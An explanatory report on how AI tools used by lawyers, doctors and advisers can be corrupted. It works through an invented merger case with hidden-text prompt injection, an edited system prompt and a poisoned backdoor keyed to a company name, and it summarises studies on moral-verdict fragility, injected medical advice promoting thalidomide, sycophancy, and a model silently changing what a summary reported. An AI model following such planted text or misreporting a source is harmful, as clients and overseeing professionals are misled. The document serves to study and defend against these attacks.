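# Attacks that corrupt the ethical judgment of AI used in professional services

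## What it means to corrupt an AI system's ethical judgment

Lawyers, doctors, accountants, consultants and financial advisers now use AI systems to review documents, draft advice and screen cases for problems. Much of this work involves ethical choices, even when it looks clerical. A tool that sorts a client's papers affects what the lawyer will notice, and a tool that compares investments can favour those that pay the adviser most. An AI system's ethical judgment, as the term is used here, is what the system treats as permitted, forbidden or owed to someone, whether or not it has a conscience. This judgment shows in the system's verdicts, warnings, refusals and advice.

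An AI system is compromised when an attacker changes its behaviour without its owner's authorisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "integrity violation" for an attack that makes an AI system work against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. Corrupted ethical judgment is a special case of this, and it is hard to spot because the output may be fluent and almost entirely accurate but still fail the client on the point that matters most.

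### The parts of a professional AI tool

The tool is built around a language model, an AI program that answers by predicting what text should come next. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, then adjust it with examples of good answers and with human ratings. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A company that sells software to law firms might fine-tune a general model on contracts and case files. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, different organisations often handle the data, the training and the finished application, so a firm may depend on several suppliers it has never dealt with.

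The vendor or the firm then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that describes the tool's role and limits and that users normally do not see. The tool also searches a store of documents, such as client files, precedents or web pages, and gives the model the relevant passages. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a firm change what the tool can draw on without retraining the model. Many tools also keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions, which the software inserts into later ones before adding the user's request.

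The software joins the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the stored notes and the request into one long text, which the model continues. As David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, a database can keep instructions and data apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can train a model to favour the system prompt, and they can label retrieved passages as data. Both measures make the model less likely to follow a stray instruction, but neither enforces a boundary between instructions and data. This weakness allows prompt injection, a term dating from 2022 for text that reaches a model from an untrusted source and that the model obeys as an instruction.

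### What professionals owe, and what the tool carries

Clients hire professionals for knowledge they lack themselves, so they cannot easily check the work. *The dark side of AI in professional services* (Trincado-Munoz, Cordasco and Vorley, 2024) traces professional duties to this gap in knowledge. Law and professional codes bind the professional to loyalty in pursuing the client's objectives and to care in doing the work. Confidentiality protects what the client reveals, and candour requires the professional to tell the client the facts that bear on the client's interests. Independence keeps other people's interests out of the advice. The commentary in the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest* treats independence and loyalty as essential to a lawyer's relationship with a client.

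When professionals delegate work to an AI tool, it does part of what these duties require. If a law partner asks it to read four thousand documents and report what matters, the partner's loyalty to the client then depends partly on that report. The duty still belongs to the partner. According to Katten's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, a law firm's summary of an American Bar Association opinion, lawyers cannot abdicate their professional judgment to such tools.

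In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) observes that conversational AI has no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in another's best interests) and could favour an advertiser over a user without the user's knowledge. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers, at least, should owe such duties to people who come to rely on an assistant over months, since developers control its behaviour and memory and users can inspect neither. A law firm's clients are even more exposed because they may never see the tool.

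### Three outcomes an observer can check

Evidence about a system's ethical judgment has to come from its output. One kind of evidence is its verdict on a case, which classifies an act as permitted, required or forbidden. Verdicts are the easiest outcome to score because experts can agree on the right answer in advance.

The text of a recommendation seldom shows whose interest it serves. Advice to settle a lawsuit, for example, may be sound, or it may suit the other side. To find out, an evaluator has to hold the facts fixed, change who stands to gain, and see whether the advice changes. Bad results are an unreliable guide because advice can serve the wrong party and still turn out well. Lange gives the example of a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits personally. Even if the venture succeeds, she has breached her duty because she made the decision under a conflict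 of interest.

The remaining outcome is whether the system flags a problem or refuses to continue. If it does neither, the finished report won't mention the problem, so its reader has nothing to object to.

A system can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov et al., 2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and reasoning mode on 279 requests that conflict with particular clauses of fifteen Russian-language professional codes. A language model judge, whose labels agreed closely with those of human specialists, separately recorded whether each answer did what the request asked, whether its content breached the clause, and whether it refused or warned. The models warned without refusing in 551 answers, but 400 of those still supplied the breaching text, so counting warnings alone would overstate the models' caution.

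Anichkov and colleagues also paired each request with a legitimate one based on the same scenario, because a model that refused everything would otherwise earn a perfect score. None of their three measures tracks who gains from an answer, so the benchmark measures verdicts and warnings more directly than it measures loyalty.

### Three ways to compromise one assistant

In an invented example, a law firm acts for Arden, a manufacturer that wants to buy a smaller company, Belmont. The firm's AI assistant reviews the documents that Belmont's advisers supply and must flag conflicts of interest. The North Carolina State Bar describes these as arising when a lawyer also has duties to somebody else, such as another current or former client, or has a personal stake in the matter. Corran, a holding company listed deep in Belmont's share register, owns 30 per cent of Belmont, and the firm also represents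 Corran in a tax dispute. A sound assistant compares the register with the firm's client list and reports the match. A partner then decides whether the firm can continue and whose written consent it needs. In each version below, the match goes unreported and the review looks complete.

Someone on Belmont's side adds white text on a white background to the share register, saying that the firm has already cleared the shareholders and need not mention them. The partner can't see this line, but the model reads it and acts on it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the tool directly. David C describes a similar attack, a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruiter's system to approve the candidate.

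The attacker only needs a way to put a document where the tool will read it, not a password. Smith (2026), a solicitor, writes in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* that an attack can arrive through disclosed documents, correspondence, pleadings, witness statements, expert reports or web research. Tiny fonts, metadata, images and invisible characters can hide the attacker's text. Smith thinks the risk in disclosure is easy to overstate, since most documents in a review predate the dispute and their authors had no reason to address a reviewer's software. The risk lies in material that people create once they expect litigation. Belmont's register carries a similar risk because it comes from the other side of a live deal.

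A hidden line usually affects one matter, or several if someone files the document in a library the whole firm searches. It works as long as the assistant keeps retrieving the document, and can last longer if the assistant stores memories between sessions. If the assistant saves a note that the firm has cleared Corran, the false statement will turn up in later sessions even after someone deletes the register.

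**A rewritten system prompt.** An intruder could instead leave the documents alone and edit the firm's system prompt. The original prompt tells the assistant to check every owner, director and adviser against the client list. The edited version limits the check to majority owners, so Corran, with its 30 per cent, drops out of the review. The new wording reads like an ordinary business rule, and the lawyers who use the tool would not normally see it.

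Editing an assistant's prompt requires write access to the place where the vendor or the firm stores it. An administrator has that access, and a supplier's employee or an outsider who has broken in may have it too. Security researchers reported a weakness of this kind in an internal assistant at the consultancy McKinsey. Once the edit takes effect, it affects every matter the assistant handles, for every user. It lasts until someone notices and restores the earlier version. Restoring it is quick if the firm has kept a copy.

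**Altered weights.** An attacker can change the model itself without touching the documents or the system prompt. Suppose the vendor fine-tunes its model on several thousand past conflict reviews, and an attacker slips in a batch in which matches with Corran go unreported. This is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Here it creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The trigger is Corran's name. The assistant handles other conflicts as well as before, and it passes any test that doesn't mention Corran.

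Anyone who supplies training examples or works for the developer or vendor could do this, and so could outsiders. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the web domains listed in a public training dataset and replace their contents. They also describe model poisoning, in which an attacker who controls a model's weights offers a doctored model for others to build on. Fine-tuning can do broader damage without a trigger, for example by removing a model's tendency to refuse.

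Every firm that uses the model receives the altered weights, although a backdoor stays dormant wherever its trigger is absent. The alterations last until someone replaces or repairs the model, and further training may not be enough to repair it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. A firm also cannot check weights by reading them, as it could a share register or a system prompt.

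### Failures that are not compromise

The assistant can also fail to raise the flag by mistake, for example if Belmont's register lists Corran under a former name and the assistant does not connect the two. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws such as inaccuracy from the study of attacks. Invented citations are also flaws of this kind. Language models sometimes produce court cases that do not exist, and Trincado-Munoz and colleagues mention two New York lawyers who were fined for a brief that contained six of them. Those lawyers failed in their duty of care, but no third party had planted the cases. According to Smith, false authorities show why lawyers must check a tool's output, and prompt injection is a reason to think as hard about its input.

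Specialists disagree about how to classify jailbreaking, the usual name for a user talking a chatbot into bad behaviour. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, guidance from a software security organisation, treats it as a form of prompt injection, while the software developer Willison (2024) holds that the two are different. For a professional firm, who the attacker is matters more than the classification. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, who gets the answer they wanted, whereas text hidden in a document comes from a third party and, as Vassilev and colleagues note, in many cases harms the user. Some cases fall in between. An associate who coaxes the assistant into clearing Corran and then shows the partner the clean report is a user, but has deceived the firm much as Belmont's hidden text would have.

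Misalignment can also be unintended. Human raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, and models trained on those ratings become sycophantic, affirming what the user already thinks. Lange treats this as a systematic product of the training method, whatever the developer's business model. A sycophantic assistant might drop its concern about Corran because the partner sounded impatient. In Erickson's advertiser example, by contrast, the company behind the tool would have biased it deliberately. That is a conflict of interest and involves no intruder, though the client may be no better off.

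A missed conflict is weak evidence of an attack because it has so many possible causes. Even models that nobody has tampered with handle conflicts of interest badly. In tests by Anichkov and colleagues, only 25 per cent of answers complied with clauses on conflicts of interest, compared with 61 per cent for clauses on confidentiality. The three best-performing models reached 65 per cent on conflicts of interest, and the other eleven reached 14 per cent. These rates would not apply directly to Arden's lawyers, because the benchmark's requests asked for text that breached a rule, while the lawyers asked their assistant to look for problems. But an investigator who suspects a compromise will need to know how the same tool handled the same kind of case beforehand, which is possible only if the firm measured it.

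## Theoretical arguments that ethical machines are easy to corrupt

Each attack on Arden's lawyers depended on a small change, such as a hidden line or an edited rule. There is a general argument that small changes are enough. To protect someone, a machine has to predict how its actions will affect that person, and it needs some model of what they want. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) pointed out in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that the same machinery works equally well for exploiting or hurting the person, and concluded that building an ethical robot also makes it easier to build an unethical one.

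### Three robots and one line of code

Their example is a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on which one. A robot assistant that could see through the cups would point to the right one. The laboratory version used two 60-centimetre humanoid robots in an arena with two positions that served as buttons. One robot stood in for the human player and did not know which button earned a reward, while the other acted as the assistant and did know.

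About once a second, the assistant's software listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action. To do this, it inferred the player's goal from the direction of travel and assumed the player would follow if the assistant pointed. It then scored the predicted outcomes and chose the action with the highest score, provided the best and worst scores were far enough apart.

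The scoring gave each robot a number between 0 and 1, *h* for the player and *e* for the assistant, which rose with the robot's distance from the wrong button. The experiments differed only in the line of code that turned these numbers into a total.

| Version | Total score | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *h* | Pointed out the correct button if the player headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere |
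| Competitive | *e* | Walked to the correct button itself, whatever the player did |
| Aggressive | −*h* | Pointed to the wrong button if the player headed for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing |

These results show how little an engineer has to change to corrupt a machine built this way. They are weaker evidence about the effect on people, because Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed the "human" to follow the assistant's pointing. The robot's ethics also depended on a single quantity, the player's outcome, whereas a lawyer's duties of candour and confidentiality can't all be reversed by flipping the sign of one quantity. The competitive robot is still a fair model of disloyalty. It predicted outcomes as well as the ethical robot did but used the predictions for its own benefit, so a test of how well it understood the game would not have detected the problem.

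Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical remedy, in which a robot would check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They still favoured building ethical robots, but argued that preventing misuse would take legislation.

### Whether to build moral machines at all

Winfield returned to the subject in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where several researchers answer critics of their field. Winfield wrote that if a robot's ethical rules take up a few lines of code, those lines become a "single point of vulnerability". Hackers can attack any robot, but Winfield considers ethical robots unusually vulnerable because corrupted rules could do so much harm. Short, explicit rules do make a robot easier to alter, but how much harm it could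 do depends mostly on its job. A robot without any ethical rules could also do a lot of damage in the same job.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject six kinds of reason for building machines that reason morally on their own, including the hope that such machines would refuse to be misused. A car that won't start for a driver who has been drinking, for example, could trap a woman trying to escape a violent partner. They would rather have engineers build "safe robots", and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. They accept tools such as Corti, which listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that a caller is having a heart attack but leaves the decision to the operator.

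Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety cannot settle every case. A robot designed only for safety might press medicine on a patient who has chosen to refuse it, and a robot that allocates scarce treatment has to weigh one patient's safety against another's. They would decide case by case which machines need moral reasoning. Neely, one of Poulsen's co-authors, adds that almost any object can be misused, and nobody insists that all objects be light just because someone could drop a heavy one from a window. Winfield is closer to the critics and doubts that it is wise to use moral machines outside the laboratory.

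Keeping a human in charge of a professional tool protects only the decisions that reach that person. Arden's partner could not rule on a conflict that the assistant had left out.

### From robots to language models

*The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024) argues that aligning a language model may make it easier to corrupt. Alignment, meaning training that steers a model towards its developers' values, gives the model a sharper distinction between good and bad answers. Once the model represents that distinction cleanly, an attacker may be able to reverse it and leave everything else intact. The argument applies even though a language model has no line of code that scores outcomes for the client, and training spreads whatever values it has across its weights.

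West and Aydin's clearest illustration concerns the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that the model computes before it answers. For some traits, the state before an answer that shows the trait differs from the state before a neutral answer by a roughly constant amount. Adding that amount pushes the model towards the trait, and subtracting it pushes the model away, much like the minus sign in the aggressive robot. An attacker without access to the model's internals might instead use a manipulative prompt or have a second model rewrite the finished answers. West and Aydin offer these examples in an opinion article and do not measure whether better-aligned models are easier to corrupt.

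A forum post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, popularised the similar idea that training a model towards a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formal mechanism for this, treating a model as a combination of personas that emerged during training. The mechanism shows how the effect could arise, but not how common it is. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* argues that the effect should not arise for simple properties when the training data already contains both the property and its opposite.

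Some experimental evidence suggests the opposite. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) compared a base version of Meta's Llama language model with versions that had gone through post-training, which teaches a model how to respond and what to value. The base model had no overall leaning, favouring the option consistent with alignment in 10 of 20 decision scenarios. Interventions in the prompt reversed its preference in 67 per cent of the eligible conditions. Post-training gave the models a leaning towards the aligned option and made that leaning harder to reverse.

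Trained values can even override a legitimate instruction. In an example from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), researchers told a model to report only what a document said. The document claimed that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, but the model's summary stated that the research had found no evidence for this, and did not indicate that anything had been changed. This is a serious fault in a tool that summarises evidence, and it shows that whoever writes the prompt does not fully control the model.

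Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that an AI system aligned in the narrow sense tries to do what its designers or users want, even when they want something malicious. They are mainly concerned with hypothetical future systems that surpass humans at almost every cognitive task, but they think a milder form of the problem may exist today. They also argue that some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid it. If a law firm's assistant faithfully follows its system prompt, it will follow the prompt just as faithfully after an attacker edits it.

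The system prompt is therefore the closest match to Vanderelst and Winfield's single line. It is short, and changing it can redirect the whole assistant. The match is imperfect because a model may refuse a prompt that openly tells it to betray a client. But the edit in Arden's case only limited the conflict check to majority owners. That wording doesn't conflict with the values the model learned in training, so the model had no basis for refusing it.

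Changing a model's weights takes more work than editing a line of code, although fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can sometimes cause much broader misbehaviour. An attacker does not always need access to the code. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users soon taught it to make offensive statements, and Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after launch.

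### Instructions and data in one stream

The hidden line in Belmont's share register worked without any change to the code, the prompt or the weights. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this weakness to one in the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. A standard introduced in the 1980s prevented this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

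Most language models receive trusted and untrusted text through the same channel. The software turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A token gets the same embedding whether it comes from the firm's system prompt or from Belmont's register. The model then repeatedly updates its representation of each position in the text by mixing in information from other positions. If the register has any weight in the mix that produces a decision, it can affect that decision. A label marking the register as untrusted is also text in that channel, and an attacker can imitate it.

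Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1 they do not overlap, and the observer never errs. At 0.9 the observer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and at 0 the observer can only toss a coin.

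Instructions and documents share ordinary words, so their representations must overlap at the embedding stage. Context changes these representations in later stages, and a model could conceivably learn to separate instructions from documents completely, but Pant and colleagues assume that it does not. They add that an attacker can encode the same content in infinitely many ways, while training covers only a finite number. They conclude that no defence inside the shared system can guarantee that a meaningless difference in form, such as a string of characters added to a request, will never change what a model refuses or permits.

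The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not establish how often attacks succeed, and Pant and colleagues accept that some defences work better than others. It also does not cover designs that enforce separation, for example by having an outside program decide what the model may do. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tested a design that puts instructions and inputs in separate streams, training two small models in both this form and the usual single-stream form on the same underlying data. Fewer attacks succeeded against the separated versions on nearly every prompt injection benchmark, so the weakness comes partly from how the models are designed.

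A perfect boundary would have stopped the model from following the hidden line's instruction, but it would not have protected Arden's lawyers, because the model could still have accepted the accompanying false statement as a fact about the deal.

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Arden's assistant can search the firm's client list and report to a partner, neither of which Belmont can do. David C advises accepting that some risk will remain and limiting what the deputy can do.

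### One tool for a thousand advisers

Winfield describes a single point of vulnerability inside one robot, but if a whole profession relies on the same tool, that tool becomes a single point of vulnerability for the profession.

If 1,000 advisers each have a 1 per cent chance of giving corrupted advice in a given year, and their failures are independent, the expected number of failures is 10. There is about a 96 per cent chance that the actual number will be between 4 and 16. If all 1,000 instead rely on one tool with a 1 per cent chance of compromise, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them fail and a 1 per cent chance that they all do.

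If ten of 1,000 advisers fail, the other 990 may notice the bad advice and can take over the affected clients. But if all of them fail together, a client who asks for a second opinion will get the same wrong answer.

If two readers each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If the second reader relies on the same tool as the first, the chance is 1 per cent, a hundred times higher. With partial dependence, where the second reader fails in one in ten of the cases where the first does, the chance is 0.1 per cent, still ten times higher than if they were independent.

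Whether two readers are independent depends on the attack. A second AI tool with its own system prompt would not be affected by an edit to the first tool's prompt, but it might still follow instructions in the same white text in the register. A partner reading a printed copy would not see that text.

The calculation assumes that a compromised tool corrupts every user's advice and that no adviser catches the error, but either assumption could be false. A backdoor triggered by Corran's name would affect only matters that involve Corran, and some advisers would check the register themselves. Human advisers are not fully independent either, since many learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidance. The chance of compromise also need not be 1 per cent for both the tool and each adviser, because a tool with 1,000 users is a more attractive target than any single adviser. If the extra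 attention raised the tool's chance of compromise to 3 per cent, the expected number of failures would be 30.

Defenders of central tools can reply that one tool is easier to inspect and repair than 1,000 separate practices. A specialist team can monitor it, and one correction reaches every user. If this cut the chance of compromise to 0.2 per cent, the expected number of failures would fall to 2, although a compromise would still affect all 1,000 advisers at once.

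This reply is strongest for the parts of a tool that people can read. Charisi and colleagues explain that engineers can potentially prove mathematically that explicit rules meet a stated requirement, but that this is much harder for learned behaviour. A vendor can quickly compare a system prompt with the approved version. It can also compare the weights with a stored copy to see whether anyone has altered them since the copy was made, but if an attacker poisoned the training data, the stored copy will contain the backdoor too.

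## Experiments that change a model's verdict by changing what it reads

A vendor that compares its system prompt and weights with stored copies will find nothing wrong if an attack came in through a document or a message. To study such attacks, researchers give a model the same case twice, once unchanged and once with some of the text altered, and count how often the answer changes. In some experiments the researchers play an attacker who wants a particular answer. In others they only vary the wording, which shows how much a model's answers change when nobody is trying to change them.

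### Moral verdicts when only the wording varies

People on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas posted there in early 2025 and used a language model to write eleven altered versions of each. Four other models then judged every version: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict.

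When run repeatedly on the original posts, the four models changed their verdicts in 8.3 per cent of cases on average, from 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 13.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3. Trivial edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is no more than the average rate of change on unedited posts. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 per cent. These retellings also dropped the forum's vocabulary, so part of the change may have come from the models no longer identifying the text as a forum post.

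Adding a sentence meant to sway the verdict altered 10.8 per cent of verdicts, and not always in the intended direction. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. The researchers then replaced the closing question with a sentence in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong, and three of the four blamed the narrator. Across all the posts, such self-justification slightly increased the share of verdicts against the narrator. An attacker who pleads a client's case too openly could therefore turn the verdict against the client.

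Changing how the question was asked changed more verdicts than changing how the story was told. On 100 unaltered posts, 22.8 per cent of verdicts changed when the models had to give their explanation before their verdict. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5 per cent, ranging from 11 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39 per cent for GPT-4.1. When the models saw only the dilemma, without instructions, 55 per cent of verdicts changed. That figure is less reliable because another model had to sort the free-form answers into the five categories, and two human annotators who did the same sorting agreed only 66 per cent of the time. Still, the verdicts clearly shifted away from blaming the narrator alone, from 38.2 per cent of cases when the models had to choose a verdict first to 9.2 per cent when they could answer freely.

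Models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude with extended thinking, changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts overall in the same kind of test.

Whoever designs the answer format for a firm's assistant therefore also decides some of its verdicts. In Arden's case, the intruder edited the system prompt to narrow the conflict check to majority owners, which a careful reader could spot. Changing the order of the answer would look even more innocent. But it would be an unreliable attack, because the intruder could not be sure which verdicts would change, and findings about everyday quarrels may not apply to conflicts of interest.

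Most of the instability was in ambiguous cases. When a model had originally blamed no one, its verdict changed 54 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent when it had blamed the other party. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found large shifts in clear-cut cases too. They put short, irrelevant passages in front of moral questions. The passages described pleasant things (such as a picnic), neutral ones (getting ready for work) or unpleasant ones (a foul smell). The scenarios included 687 clear-cut choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 ambiguous ones. The researchers tested three small open models, with three or four billion weights each, and GPT-4.1.

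Their measure was the probability the model gave to the action that follows a moral rule, divided by the combined probability of both actions. In the clear-cut scenarios, every kind of passage lowered this figure for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, including the pleasant ones. Unpleasant passages lowered it by more than 30 percentage points on average. Compared with neutral passages, though, unpleasant ones lowered it by only a little over 10 points even for the worst-affected model. Most of Llama's fall therefore came from having any extra text in front of the question. A fall in probability also doesn't necessarily change the answer, since a model that goes from 95 to 65 per cent still prefers the same action.

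GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the test, was less affected. Its judgments of other people's behaviour in 500 everyday situations and 250 forum posts did not shift significantly, although it became slightly less likely to follow moral rules in the clear-cut choices. This study did not involve an attacker either, but it suggests that a small, inexpensive model in a professional tool could give different verdicts on the same facts depending on what else is in the file.

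### Moral verdicts under deliberate pressure

An attacker who wants a particular answer can press the model for it. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The largest had 38 billion weights. Each model judged scenarios that combined an image with a question, for which human experts had supplied the right answers. The models then judged the same scenarios under five kinds of manipulation, and the researchers counted how many verdicts flipped.

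| Manipulation | Average share of verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Forcing the model's answer to begin with the opposite verdict | 63% |
| A user who keeps disagreeing, for up to five rounds | 59% |
| An invented justification in the text of the question | 43% |
| An invented justification printed inside the image | 25% |
| A tick or a cross placed over the image | 12–13% |

The overall average of 40.3 per cent depends on this mix of manipulations, and few attackers could use all of them. An attacker can force the opening words of an answer only by controlling the software that runs the model, and can argue for five rounds only as the user. Belmont's side could do neither, because it only supplied a document.

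The figures for invented justifications are more relevant to Belmont. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of story in both conditions, and it flipped far more verdicts when it was in the text of the question than when it was inside the image. The story's placement therefore seems to matter, although some models may have had trouble reading the text in the image.

Not every flip was clearly a failure, either. Some justifications appealed to invented laws or customs, and a person who couldn't check those claims might reasonably change their mind too. By contrast, one invented justification said that a refugee whom officials had separated from their children was a criminal. Liu and colleagues hold that this does not make the separation acceptable, and most people would agree.

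Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, simulated a user who adds another source of pressure in each new round of questioning. They began with an ethical question and had a language model rewrite it to include urgency, distress, deception, moral uncertainty or a conflict of interest. For example, a question about settling a workplace dispute fairly became one from someone who had five minutes to decide, a close friend in the dispute and a manager who expected support. Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered the rewritten questions. The researchers reported that the models' behaviour got worse as the pressure accumulated, sometimes suddenly.

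This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Several of the paper's results tables have algebraic symbols in place of numbers, and the others disagree. One gives Llama an average robustness of 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.46, while another gives Llama 0.54 and GPT-4o 0.93. The scoring is also crude. A program lowered an answer's score if it found toxic language or any of 24 patterns of unsafe advice, and raised the score if it found stock phrases of refusal. A good adviser would help with the workplace dispute rather than refuse, so the score could reward the less useful answer. At best, the study measured refusals and openly harmful text, which are weak evidence of whether the advice was right.

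### Medical advice with an altered message

Professional advice is harder to score than a moral verdict, but some medical recommendations are plainly unsafe. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025) used such recommendations to test whether an attacker could make a model recommend the wrong treatment.

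The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient consults a chatbot. Each conversation had six turns: the patient's complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, a recommendation, a question about safety and follow-up advice. They ran every scenario three times with an attack and three times without on each of three lightweight models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), for a total of 216 conversations.

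In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden text to the patient's request for treatment. Some of this text used the patient's details to make a product seem suitable, such as red ginseng for someone with diabetes. In the most dangerous scenarios, the text cited invented guidelines or research. In one such scenario, it promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

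The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4 per cent), compared with 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack (3.7 per cent). GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every attacked conversation. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36, and refused to recommend thalidomide in each of three attempts. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the unsafe recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

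In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined attack on three stronger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of them recommended it without the attack. These results show that the attack can work on strong models, but not how often it would. A model that recommended the drug only half the time would still do so in all five runs about once in every 32 sets of five, and repeating one scenario doesn't show how the models would respond to the other eleven.

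Both tests gave the attacker unusually good access. Lee and colleagues assumed that someone had altered the user's message before it reached the model, for example through a malicious browser extension, so the added text looked like the patient's own words. A rule against obeying instructions in documents would not have helped, because a doctor's assistant is supposed to act on what the user tells it. An attacker who controls the browser might also be able to rewrite the model's answer before the patient sees it, and then the model's ability to resist would hardly matter.

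Models can comply too readily with users' requests even when no attacker is involved. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models illogical requests that misrepresented the relationship between equivalent drugs. Some models complied every time, although they had the information needed to identify the requests as illogical. Telling the models they could refuse and prompting them to recall the relevant facts greatly improved the results, as did fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues' attack exploited the same tendency to comply and added false evidence.

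Lee and colleagues measured unsafe advice, not loyalty. The ginseng scenarios come closest to testing loyalty, because the attacker had chosen a product for the model to promote and the patient's condition was the same with and without the attack. The researchers scored whether the model recommended ginseng, which a company selling it would want, but did not examine whether the model would have favoured one seller over another.

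The 94.4 per cent is also a success rate for messages an attacker has altered, in an experiment with no clinician to catch the error, so it does not show how often harm would occur. If attackers altered one consultation in 10,000, then at the study's rates attacks would cause about one unsafe recommendation per 10,000 consultations, and the models' ordinary errors would cause about 370. Real consultations would produce different numbers, because the researchers chose scenarios in which a bad answer would be easy to recognise. The calculation only shows that a very successful attack can still be a small part of the total risk if few attackers can carry it out.

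### False statements and unsafe orders

A false statement, like the one in Belmont's share register, can mislead a model even if the model follows no hidden instruction. In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how often models accept false statements in medical text.

Two physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also used health myths from social media and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*, a commentary on the study, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai's announcement gives nine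 models and more than a million prompts.

The basic prompt asked the models to identify any incorrect or fabricated information. They still accepted the false claim in nearly a third of cases overall and in almost half of the discharge notes, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study for healthcare managers. The study therefore measured whether models flag false information when that is their only task, which is close to what Arden's lawyers wanted from their assistant.

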